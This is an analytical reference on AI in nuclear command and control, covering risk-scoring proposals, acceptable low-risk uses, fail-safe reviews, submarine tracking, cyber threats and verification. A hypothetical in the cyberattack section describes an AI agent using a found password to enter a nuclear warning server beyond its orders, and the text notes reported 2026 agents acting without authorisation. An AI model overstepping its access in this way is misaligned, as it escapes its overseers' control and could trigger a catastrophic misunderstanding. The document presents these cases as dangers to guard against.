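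The assessment of the model covers five properties. Transparency is how well people can understand how the model reaches an output. Generalisability is the range of tasks it can handle, performance is how well it does them, and scalability is how much it improves with more data and computing power. Reliability covers confident false outputs, vulnerability to cyberattack, and alignment, meaning whether the model follows human intentions and stays under control. High performance does not automatically lower the risk score, because Saltini thinks larger and more capable models bring new dangers, especially if nobody can explain their outputs.

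The assessment of the place has two parts. One is the impact of a failure:

| Impact | Saltini's examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring equipment, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying preparations for a launch, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

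The other part is autonomy, which ranges from light automation of a single task, through systems in which people make the crucial decisions, to full autonomy.

Saltini proposes that the five states develop these ratings into a scoring system and agree on a threshold. They would then keep the riskiest models, particularly large language models, out of the functions where a failure would do the most harm. This moratorium would last until the models became "entirely interpretable" and their technical risks were solved. Saltini wrote in her 2025 brief that no technique could yet make large, complex models interpretable without some loss of performance. The "pause" could therefore last a very long time, and a government that signed it should probably expect it to work as a ban.

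A deep-learning program that combines satellite and radar data to estimate whether an attack is under way has poor transparency. It performs only one task, so it is more predictable than a language model, but nobody can measure its performance on real attacks, and an enemy could try to deceive it. It would therefore have to be rated poorly for reliability until someone proved otherwise. Its autonomy is limited if an officer must approve the warning.

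The impact rating is hard to assign because attack assessment is not among Saltini's examples. A government that wanted the program could call it sensor-data analysis, which is rated moderate, while a critic could compare it to identifying preparations for a launch, which is rated high. If the threshold for the moratorium lay between the two ratings, the choice of label would determine whether the moratorium covered the program. The five states would therefore have to agree on a list of functions before the scores were useful. "High" seems the right rating for a program from which a leader could learn that a war has begun.

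The method of combining the scores matters too. Suppose the states rate the model's risk and the impact of failure from 1 to 4 and multiply them. A language model that chooses communication paths would score 4 × 1 = 4. A simple, transparent, well-tested program that controls autonomous retaliation would also score 1 × 4 = 4, even though it is the one almost everyone wants to ban. Adding the scores also gives a tie. The states could avoid this result by prohibiting some functions outright, whatever the software, and scoring only the rest.

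### The prohibitions proposed in 2025

The explicit prohibitions in the framework from the Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group instead mostly concern what states do to each other. The framework grew out of meetings between experts from the five states from 2022 to December 2024. The parties would promise not to use AI to falsify data about the readiness of nuclear forces, not to create or spread poisoned datasets, and not to mount cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command systems or crisis communications. They would also avoid AI that might start a pre-emptive strike by itself because an algorithm had predicted an attack.

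Limits on a state's own use of AI appear mainly among the principles. People would keep control over starting and carrying out all nuclear decisions, and AI would only support them. An air gap, meaning no data connection, would also separate the launch command from the systems for warning and decision support. Software could not send an order across the gap, so a person would have to relay the decision. This would rule out the automatic mode in the American dead-hand proposal, but it would not stop a false assessment from persuading the person.

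The two proposals cover the seven uses unevenly.

| Use | Saltini's moratorium | Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides on or executes a launch | Covered for high-risk models | Excluded by the principle of human control |
| Dead hand | Covered for high-risk models, but perhaps not for a rule-based system | Excluded if fully automatic, unclear if officers make the final choice |
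| Predelegation triggered by AI | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Attack assessment without a human check | Depends on the impact rating | Excluded, because people must assess AI inputs against another source |
| Language models recommending nuclear options | Covered | Allowed as decision support |
| Models that learn in service | Not addressed | Not addressed, though states would audit their systems |
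| One AI layer for several warning channels | Not addressed directly | Partly covered by the second source of input |

The two proposals disagree most sharply about language models that advise leaders. Saltini would exclude them because of the type of system they are, while the institute and its partner would allow them if a person assessed the advice. For now, Saltini's position is safer, because the evidence that models are inconsistent is much stronger than the evidence that a hurried leader would notice. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter as a system with fixed rules that pass the decision to officers in a bunker. Neither proposal would clearly prohibit such a system, although it is the only one of the seven uses that a state is known to have built.

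## Which uses might be accepted, and under what conditions?

A ban on all AI in nuclear command and control would forbid some software that could make nuclear weapons safer. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought AI was most useful where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can oversee the results. Five uses roughly fit this description: predicting which parts will fail, defending networks against intruders, training crews, routing messages, and filtering sensor data for human analysts. Experts have written much more about predicting failures for maintenance than about network defence or routing, so the case for accepting network defence and routing depends more on reasoning about how they would work.

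All five uses could still affect a decision to launch, often because one system's output becomes another's input. States could accept these uses on the condition that outputs passed between systems do not influence that decision.

### How lower-risk uses could reach a launch decision

Predictive maintenance uses records of past faults and readings such as temperature or vibration to forecast which parts will fail, so that technicians can replace them first. It could make both missiles and warning systems more reliable. A worn-out chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. A program that flagged the chip in time would have prevented them, but nobody knows whether the chip showed any detectable sign of failing.

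A maintenance forecast could affect a launch decision if warning software also used it. If a model predicted that a radar would soon fail, the software might give that radar's readings less weight and so ignore the one sensor that correctly showed no missiles. A House Armed Services Committee draft for the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon try linking near-real-time monitoring of weapon platforms to command-and-control systems as well as to maintenance. The draft section does not single out AI or nuclear weapons, but a similar link in a nuclear force would allow forecasts to affect launch decisions in this way. A state could prevent this by sending the forecasts only to maintenance staff. Warning officers would then hear about a faulty radar from the technicians who had inspected it.

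Network defence programs learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual, and they can search far more traffic than people can. But a program with the power to cut suspicious connections could cut off a radar or a command post, and in a crisis officers might mistake the sudden loss of contact for the start of an attack. An intruder who took over the program would also gain its access to the network. The workshop participants warned that hackers can get even supposedly secure models to ignore their restrictions almost instantly.

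A reasonable rule would let the program act by itself on office computers. On a warning or command link, it could only raise an alert, and a person would decide whether to disconnect the link. At least one backup link should be beyond the program's reach. The rule would give some intruders more time to do damage, but that risk seems worth accepting because the loss of a warning or command link could look like an attack.

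In training, AI could write more varied exercises than staff have time to prepare, and could play the adversary. The workshop participants thought language models might suit training and war games, but said the risks were poorly understood. One risk is that exercise data could reach the live displays, as happened in 1979, so crews should train on separate equipment.

Crews could still learn bad habits on separate equipment. In Payne's simulations, the models never made a concession. Officers who trained for years against such an opponent might expect the same of a real one and interpret an ambiguous signal accordingly. Experts on the rival country should therefore review the scenarios, and many exercises should end with a false alarm or a peaceful settlement.

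AI could route messages around broken cables and satellites faster than operators can. Saltini's framework rates the impact of a failure here as low, which is probably an underestimate. If the router lost a message correcting a false warning, a leader could act on that warning. A router failure could also look like a lost link to the leadership, which was one of Perimeter's two tests for an attack.

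The router should not be able to read or change the messages it carries. The sender can attach a code calculated from the text and a secret key, and the receiving equipment can repeat the calculation and reject the message if even one character has changed. This protects the content of an order but does not guarantee that it arrives, so crews would also need a channel that does not depend on the router and a rule against treating silence alone as proof of an attack.

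Filtering sensor data is the closest of the five uses to the launch decision. A filter could set aside events known to be harmless, such as announced space launches, so that analysts can concentrate on the rest. It could also reduce the information overload that Slovic and Lin fear in a crisis. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop considered early warning low-stakes when older, rule-based programs combine the data, but they became more worried when generative AI, which includes language models, came up. But any type of filter could discard the reading that would have exposed a false alarm.

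One safeguard is to let the software rank readings but not delete them, and to have analysts check a random sample of those at the bottom. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the low-ranked readings matters, and analysts check 500 a day. They would have a 39% chance of finding at least one mistake on the first day (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) and a 97% chance within a week (1 − 0.999³⁵⁰⁰). Sampling would therefore reveal a faulty filter fairly quickly in peacetime, but it would be almost useless during a twenty-minute warning, when officers still need a sensor that bypasses the filter.

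### Lin's five principles

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, complains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the literature dwells on how AI could go wrong. He thinks these worries have some foundation but are only a small part of what analysts should discuss. He describes a range of uses, from AI that decides on a launch, which he calls absurd, to auto-complete in a word processor, which nobody objects to. Most serious proposals fall between these extremes, and their benefits may or may not outweigh their risks.

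The complaint is fair, but Lin has little evidence about benefits either. He mostly describes what AI could do, and he acknowledges that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. Without that information, critics and supporters are both guessing about how well it performs.

He offers policymakers five principles:

1. People remain the most important element of nuclear command and control. A phrase such as "meaningful human control" is better than "in the loop" because it directs attention to what people actually do.
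2. Nobody can judge the risks of AI separately from a country's nuclear forces and plans. A false warning is more dangerous if the country has silo-based missiles that it might launch before they are hit.
3. Rivals are very unlikely to agree on limits, because an inspector cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs.
4. Each country can still reduce the risks of its own AI through self-restraint.
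5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control. The United States continuously screens people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as debt or drug misuse, and AI could flag records for a human reviewer.

Under the fourth principle, Lin lists six conditions that make a use less risky. Two programs can illustrate how these conditions apply. One forecasts failures in missile guidance parts, and the other combines all early-warning data to judge whether an attack is under way.

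| Lin's condition | Forecasting part failures | Judging whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually, unless one error affects every missile | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Yes, airlines do | No close equivalent |
| People have time to review the output | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| Clear facts show whether the output was right | Yes, if technicians test the parts they remove | For false alarms, but there are no real attacks to test against |
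| The rest of the system works without it | Yes, technicians can return to a fixed schedule | Only if officers still receive the separate readings |
| Something can limit the damage if it fails | Yes, inspections and spare parts | Only if the leader can afford to wait |

The maintenance program meets nearly all the conditions, but replacing a part before it fails hides whether it would have failed. Technicians therefore need to test removed parts to learn how good the forecasts are. The warning program meets two conditions at best, and both depend on choices outside the software.

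Lin's other principles support the same conclusion. A technician can check a forecast by examining the part, but a leader may have nothing to check the warning program's assessment against. The country's forces matter for both programs. Britain depends on submarines alone, so it would suffer more than the United States from an undetected fault that affected every submarine missile, but it has less reason to act quickly on a warning. A government can adopt safeguards for either program without an international agreement. The best argument for the warning program comes from Lin's fifth principle, because a program that caught false alarms would strengthen human control.

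Lin argues that a program combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have taken the 1979 simulation for a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report during an attack. But the sensors themselves showed no attack in 1979. A program that received its data from the same computer as the displays would probably have made this mistake, but one connected directly to the sensors would have received evidence that the alarm was false. His example is therefore a stronger argument for controlling where a program gets its data than for keeping AI out of warning altogether.

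Lin also advises that a use makes more sense the more of the six conditions it meets. Because the conditions have no common scale, as he admits, counting them could mislead. He notes that an AI system for launching missiles would be less risky if someone could disable a missile launched by accident, but he does not mean that anyone should build such a system. For uses close to a launch decision, it would be safer to make some of the conditions compulsory, especially time for review and the ability to work without the AI.

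### Who judges a proposed use?

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop in February 2025 thought American policy lacked both agreed guidance or metrics for judging proposed uses of AI in NC3 and an agreed way to compare AI with other solutions. The second gap may matter more, because a program can pass every test and still be a worse choice than a simpler upgrade.

The Federation of American Scientists recommended that the US government compare AI with reorganisation, simpler technology and changes in doctrine before installing it. The best time to do this is while the United States is still designing its new NC3 system, because separating systems later would probably cost more.

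Congress has since begun to fill the first gap. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The act also requires a security policy for all military AI that covers dangers such as poisoned training data. It further requires a task force to create isolated computing environments where the armed forces can experiment safely.

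These measures should give officials a common way to test a model. They could cover software for NC3, but the Congressional Research Service's selective summary describes no provision specific to NC3 and no requirement to compare AI with other solutions. The Pentagon may have classified guidance on both.

More rules may follow. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the next year's act that emphasises human judgement but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and autonomy. A summary by PolicyRisk lists using AI to decide a nuclear launch among the uses the bill would restrict. That is the easiest use to reject, and restricting it would not help an official decide whether to accept a filter or a router.

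### Fail-safe reviews

Governments could examine such uses through an existing procedure, the nuclear fail-safe review, which is an independent check of the safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. The name comes from engineering, where a fail-safe system does no serious harm when a part breaks. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces an early nuclear use of the term to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. The Air Force wanted to be able to launch its bombers on warning, knowing that they would not continue to their targets without a specific instruction. If communications failed, the bombers would turn back.

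The United States held its first comprehensive review from 1990 to 1992, after Senator Sam Nunn pressed for one. Former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick led the commission, which produced more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use, according to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024). As one result, the Navy added coded locks to its submarines' Trident missiles in the late 1990s.

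In March 2020 Nunn proposed that all nuclear-armed states conduct such reviews, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. Congress ordered a second American review in December 2021. It covered the safety, security and reliability of the weapons, NC3, and the systems for warning and attack assessment, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*. This scope was wide enough to include AI, but the new threats Congress named were in cyber, space and information warfare.

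The reviewers finished in 2024, and the government has published little about their findings. In October 2025 Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* states that it has. The Initiative is probably right, because it worked with Congress to secure the review.

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued that every country with nuclear weapons now needs a review designed with AI in mind. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed, that engineers could test them adequately and that human judgement was central to decisions. AI weakens all three assumptions. It also affects many connected systems at once, so inspecting one piece of equipment at a time could miss, for example, a maintenance forecast that ends up in a warning program. Developers of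 advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

Her argument is strongest on the connections between systems. Reviewers could trace each AI output to every person and program that receives it, which would reveal paths that no test of a single model could find. Each state could also start these reviews without waiting for a treaty or for its rivals.

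Independence may be harder to achieve, especially in China's highly centralised command. Berghofer knew of no country besides the United States that had carried out a comprehensive review. France has related legal controls that separate responsibility for the security of its weapons from responsibility for using them, and it reports on these controls to parliament. Britain has a secretive group that appears to audit the weaknesses of its deterrent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, but does not list Russia among them.

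Reviews would also need to be much more frequent than the two American ones, which were thirty years apart. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that armed forces absorb AI slowly enough for agreements to remain useful for years, but a state could still install and retrain a model many times in three decades. It would make more sense to repeat the relevant part of a review whenever a state installs a model, retrains it or connects it to something new.

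### Conditions for acceptance

To decide whether to accept a use, reviewers can ask whether people can undo a mistake before it does serious harm, how far the output is from a launch decision, whether someone can check the output without relying on the AI, and whether tests can show how often the AI fails. Commercial experience helps most with testing. Perry World House points out that companies' testing practices are already partly public, so governments could cite them in an agreement more easily than those of classified programmes.

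By these standards, predictive maintenance is the easiest of the five uses to accept and sensor filtering is the hardest. The ratings below are this reference's own synthesis and apply to a state that has adopted the safeguards described above.

| Use | Reversibility | Distance from the launch decision | Independent check | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | High: technicians can inspect the part again | Far, if forecasts stay out of warning systems | Physical inspection | High: technicians can test the parts they remove |
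| Network defence | Medium: staff can restore a link, but perhaps not within minutes | Medium, if a person must approve cutting warning or command links | A call over a backup link | Medium: staged intrusions cover known methods, but not new ones |
| Training and exercises | Medium: staff can drop a bad scenario, but habits last | Far, if the equipment is separate | Review by experts on the rival | Medium: instructors can measure crews' skills, but not the realism of an imagined war |
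| Communications routing | High for most messages, low for an urgent one that arrives late | Near: the router may carry the launch order | Authentication codes and a separate channel | Medium: engineers can break links on purpose, but can only simulate nuclear damage |
| Filtering sensor data | High in peacetime, low during an alarm | Near: the filter affects what officers see | A sensor that bypasses the filter | Medium: records of false alarms exist, but not of real attacks |

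## Should the norms reach beyond nuclear command systems?

A norm limited to NC3 would miss much of what could push a leader towards nuclear war. The software that tracks a rival's submarines, breaks into its networks or picks conventional targets usually belongs to other parts of the armed forces. According to NTI (2025), the Nuclear Threat Initiative's science advisers worried that keeping a human in the loop of nuclear decisions may be necessary but insufficient when commercial technology is changing so fast.

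### Software outside the nuclear chain

Shanahan argued in 2025 that AI was "all but certain" to enter systems adjacent to the nuclear chain, whatever governments decided about NC3 itself. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary networks, sensors and platforms feed into the nuclear enterprise or could. By September 2026 Shanahan thought the most consequential risks might come from AI that changes the information around nuclear decisions, speeds up those decisions and acts on people's behalf, rather than from AI with direct authority over the weapons.

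Suppose a computer-vision program counts vehicles in satellite photographs of a rival's missile base. It mistakes ten fuel trucks for missile launchers and reports that the launchers have left their garrison. A language model includes the number in a daily intelligence summary, and a regional commander reads it and raises the alert level of some bombers. When a radar shows something odd the next morning, the nuclear warning officers already believe that the rival is dispersing its missiles. None of the software was part of NC3, and the officers may not know that any AI was involved. The language model that invented a nuclear cargo for a Chinese ship in 2026 was also outside NC3.

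Shanahan wants governments to map these influences, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. A government could do both without a rival's agreement. But if nearly every assessment carried the same disclosure label, officers would soon stop noticing it. A more useful label would show which claims came from a model and whether anyone had confirmed them.

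### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A country's second-strike capability depends largely on weapons that an enemy cannot find, such as submarines hidden in the ocean and mobile launchers that keep moving. AI could make both easier to find. A program could pick out likely launchers in satellite images, compare them with radio signals and past movements, and work out where to point the next satellite. It could also search recordings from many underwater sensors for faint traces of submarines and send uncrewed vessels to investigate.

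An attacker would have to keep track of a launcher after finding it, because at 60 kilometres an hour it could be 30 kilometres away by the time a missile arrived half an hour later. The attacker would have to do the same for almost every other launcher, because even one that survived could destroy a city.

Small improvements can make a large difference, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a country has 40 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others.

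| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | About 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | About 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | About 67% |

Going from 90% to 99% per launcher turns a nearly hopeless attack into one that would probably succeed. The country that owns the launchers cannot know the attacker's figure and may assume the worst. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a model that can detect one camouflaged launcher could probably detect them all. For the same reason, one good type of decoy might work against it everywhere.

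Su and colleagues found this worry in several countries. In a 2023 report, a House of Lords committee accepted that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Britain has particular reason for concern because only its submarines carry nuclear weapons. In the United States, a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, argued that new detection technology might expose American submarines, and proposed mobile land-based missiles as a remedy. Yet a 2018 paper from Tsinghua University described growing Chinese and Russian fears that better tracking would expose their mobile launchers.

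A country that doubts its second-strike capability can build more weapons or prepare to launch on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's Rocket Force, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. American officials also suspect that China is moving towards launch on warning. Su and colleagues add that nobody has yet directly linked AI to that effort.

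Tracking software can therefore make a mistake inside NC3 more dangerous without being connected to NC3. A country that is confident its missiles would survive an attack can wait out an ambiguous alarm. If it fears losing them, it has only minutes to decide, and a false alarm it would once have ignored could start a war. This could happen even if both countries kept all their promises about human control.

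There are also reasons to think the danger is manageable. The Tsinghua paper, as Saalman summarises it, argued that a country could respond by strengthening its silos, and that better reconnaissance might even help distrustful rivals by giving them more credible information. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, likewise expects ordinary deterrence to keep working as long as second-strike forces remain reliable. But better tracking puts that reliability in doubt, so the argument depends on how well those forces can stay hidden.

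A ban on AI tracking would be very hard to write. The sensors that search for missile submarines also search for the attack submarines that threaten ships, and satellite images also help governments monitor arms agreements. States could instead promise not to send uncrewed vessels after one another's missile submarines in agreed waters, but agreeing on the waters would reveal roughly where the submarines patrol.

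### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Some cyberattacks on nuclear command would be deliberate. Jiang describes Chinese concern about the American "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to stop enemy missiles before launch, for example by disabling their electronics or cutting their links to command. AI could help an attacker find weaknesses faster and exploit more of them at once. The defender might then fear that its weapons would not work when needed, and feel the same pressure to act early as if it feared losing them.

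Some intrusions into nuclear networks could happen by accident. For example, an AI agent ordered to disrupt a rival's military supply network might find a password that also works elsewhere and use it to enter a communications server that relays nuclear warning messages. If the rival's engineers discovered the intruder, they would have no way of seeing its orders. They might reasonably conclude that someone was trying to blind them before a strike.

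Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes how AI agents being tested in 2026 acted on outside systems without authorisation.

Experts differ on how well defenders are coping. In the talk *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a speaker from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says defenders mostly have the advantage but will probably not keep it for long. Jiang is gloomier, and cites a report by the AI company Anthropic as evidence that traditional defences are "completely inadequate" against AI agents. Both judgements are about computer networks in general. Much of the American NC3 is old, which may make it unfamiliar to attackers, but replacing it will bring in new software and new connections.

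Governments that already accuse each other of hacking would also struggle to convince each other that an intrusion was accidental. American officials blame China for the series of intrusions known as "Typhoon". In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security claimed to have evidence that the US National Security Agency had been attacking China's National Time Service Center since 2022.

### Systems that serve conventional and nuclear forces

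The same satellite, radar or command post can serve both conventional and nuclear forces. According to a study cited by Saalman and written for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, China's early-warning data is thought to go to joint theatre command posts, which would also run a conventional war. Launch orders would probably bypass these posts and go from the Central Military Commission to the missile units.

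In a war over Taiwan, an American commander would have good military reasons to destroy such a post. China might then lose part of its nuclear warning when it most needed it, and suspect that the attack was meant to do this. Targeting software could make the mistake more likely. A program that ranks targets by their value to the conventional war would put the post near the top, and could not account for a nuclear role that China keeps secret. Human planners could make the same mistake, but they would choose fewer targets and have more time to ask questions.

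Armed forces are trying to shorten that time. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that the person approving a strike always has the time or information to challenge the software. American policy calls for human "control" over nuclear decisions but only human "judgment" over conventional force, so the strike on the Chinese post would fall under the looser standard.

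In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit Nur Khan air base, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Neither country is one of the five states. Su and colleagues describe the missiles as having AI-based guidance and target recognition. They quote an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister as saying that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The episode is good evidence that a conventional strike can raise fears of a nuclear attack, but weaker evidence that AI adds to this danger, because the missile's speed and the base's location would have caused the same alarm with older guidance.

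Private companies own some of the shared equipment. Jiang worries about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, because armed forces could use it in a crisis. He adds that a cyberattack on satellites or their ground stations could also compromise nuclear command. A promise by governments about their own NC3 would not cover a company that carries military messages.

### The proposals by Sisson and Jiang

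In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai each proposed rules that would cover some of these dangers. Their proposals appeared in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both have taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. A Reuters report in The Straits Times describes their recommendations.

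Sisson argued that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. The agent that strayed into the warning server would clearly have violated her rule, but the rule would still allow a general to order the same attack.

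Jiang proposed explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. In his own brief that May, Jiang had gone further on NC3, suggesting that the two countries refrain from any attack on each other's AI systems within it, including data poisoning. He also wanted them to look for ways to avoid attacking shared equipment when doing so could cause a misunderstanding.

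The May version offers more protection, because a country that finds an intruder in its warning system will be frightened whether or not a person sent it. But it would require the United States to give up part of its left-of-launch strategy, which seems unlikely. Sisson's rule would require much less. Even a government that intends to keep the option of attacking NC3 has good reason to prevent software from doing so on its own.

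The shared definition of "meaningful human control" that Jiang wants would have to cover cyber operations too. An agent may take thousands of steps in an hour, so nobody could approve each one. Approving only the general aim would give too little control, since the agent in the example was still pursuing its aim when it entered the server. A person could instead approve a list of networks, with technical barriers to keep the agent off all others. This would work less well where a network that the attacker believes is purely conventional also carries a rival's nuclear traffic.

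Jiang's fourth proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing hotline, because Chinese officials declined to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

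This is a serious objection to a hotline that depends on conversation. It is a weaker objection to a standard warning that needs no answer and that duty officers on both sides have permission to send immediately. The officers receiving the warning would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a real attacker would also have an incentive to call its first move an accident. The warning would be more credible if it included instructions for stopping the intrusion.

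In his May brief, Jiang also proposed banning uncrewed platforms from carrying nuclear weapons, first in places such as the Taiwan Strait and South China Sea and eventually worldwide. A worldwide ban would prohibit Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed torpedo. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly endorsed the September proposals.

### A narrow rule or a broad one?

A narrow rule would cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons and perhaps the warnings and advice that inform it. Leaders would give up little by accepting it, since few of them, as AI Frontiers argues, want to hand over a launch decision anyway. A narrow rule is also easier to explain to a warning crew or a software supplier. But all five states could obey it and still use their conventional forces to hunt one another's submarines, probe one another's networks and bomb command posts that serve both nuclear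 and conventional forces.

A broad rule would cover these activities, but it would also apply to forces that none of the five states will readily limit. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, according to Military Times. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes American, Chinese and Russian forces racing to add AI to their conventional systems as well as their nuclear command. Britain and France are unlikely to accept limits on anti-submarine warfare while Russian submarines patrol the Atlantic.

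An article from Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, calls a complete ban on AI unrealistic even inside NC3 and recommends mutually acceptable red lines instead. A complete ban outside NC3 is even less plausible. Negotiators who insisted on one might end up with wording as vague as China's "relevant weapons systems", which every government can interpret to suit itself.

Both objections are strong, and they suggest a two-part text. The first part would firmly prohibit AI in a short list of nuclear functions and include Sisson's rule that only a person may start a cyberattack on NC3. The second would let conventional forces use AI but call for specific precautions where their operations could affect a nuclear decision.

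| Danger | First part: firm rule | Second part: precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence software misleads leaders | A person checks an attack assessment against independent data | Agencies disclose which claims in a nuclear assessment came from AI |
| Tracking weakens second-strike capability | None | Talks on uncrewed vessels that follow missile submarines |
| An AI agent enters nuclear networks | No cyberattack on NC3 without a human order | Barriers around approved targets, and a standard incident message |
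| A conventional strike hits shared equipment | None | A nuclear specialist reviews AI-selected command posts, radars and satellites before a strike |

The best argument for dividing the text is that the five states could adopt the first part even if they failed to agree on the second. If China and the United States could not agree about submarines, the five could still prohibit AI from launching weapons. The division would also suit the two countries' habits. China usually writes about military AI as a whole, while the United States has kept its nuclear promises separate from its policy on other weapons. Negotiators could also update the precautions as the technology changed, without reopening the prohibitions. In an essay on the Brookings dialogue's earlier work, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recommends starting with Sisson's idea of a hierarchy of risks (Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in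 the military domain*). Such a hierarchy could help negotiators decide which dangers belong in which part.

Negotiators would have to define the boundary by function. Because China and the United States define NC3 differently, a rule about attacks on "NC3" might protect an American radar but not a Chinese one. A rule about attacks on "systems that warn of a nuclear attack or carry launch orders" would protect both. It would still not resolve how to protect shared equipment that a state prefers not to identify. Identifying a command post as nuclear might spare it in a war, but might also help an enemy target it. States might also connect ordinary headquarters to a nuclear network in order to claim protection for them.

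A more political risk is that governments would sign the prohibitions, announce that they had dealt with AI and nuclear weapons, and ignore the precautions. Tracking would be the easiest subject to drop, since the table lists only talks about it and the navies involved would prefer not to hold any. The part containing the prohibitions could therefore set a date by which each state must report what it has done about the precautions.

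## Why would rivals keep a rule they can hardly verify?

Any rule on AI in nuclear command will cover software that the five states can hide from one another. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not a program. Engineers can change a program in hours, and these programs run inside some of a state's most secret systems. Each government would therefore have to guess, in part, whether its rivals were keeping the rule when deciding whether to keep it. It might still keep the rule if restraint served its own interests and it had some reason to expect the same from the others.

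### What an inspector could check

Earlier nuclear agreements limited things that both sides could see or measure. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the United States and the Soviet Union verified compliance with some treaties using only satellites and, presumably, spies. Under others, they also declared the number, type and location of their weapons, and checked each other's declarations with satellites, radar and on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurement.

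Physical measurements could settle even hard cases in nuclear arms control. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The paper finds no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to explain the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can understand, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

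In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin calls any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable", partly because a determined state could easily disguise the purpose of its code. Su and colleagues add that an inspector who found the AI would still have to establish how far it had influenced a decision and what the people involved had done. They think the necessary access is practically impossible to obtain, even between cooperating states.

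CSET's *AI Verification*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, suggests limiting inspections to the parts of a system that AI must not control, which the report calls "verification zones". In a nuclear system, the zone could be the equipment that sends the launch order. If inspectors confirmed that no AI could operate it, they would not need to see the warning software.

This idea suggests that Lin's conclusion does not hold for at least one rule, the ban on AI that launches weapons. But a state would have to let a rival's engineers examine its launch controls, and their findings might be out of date after the next software update. The idea also would not help verify a rule about AI warnings or advice.

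Access that reassures a rival may also help it plan an attack. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how this can become a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

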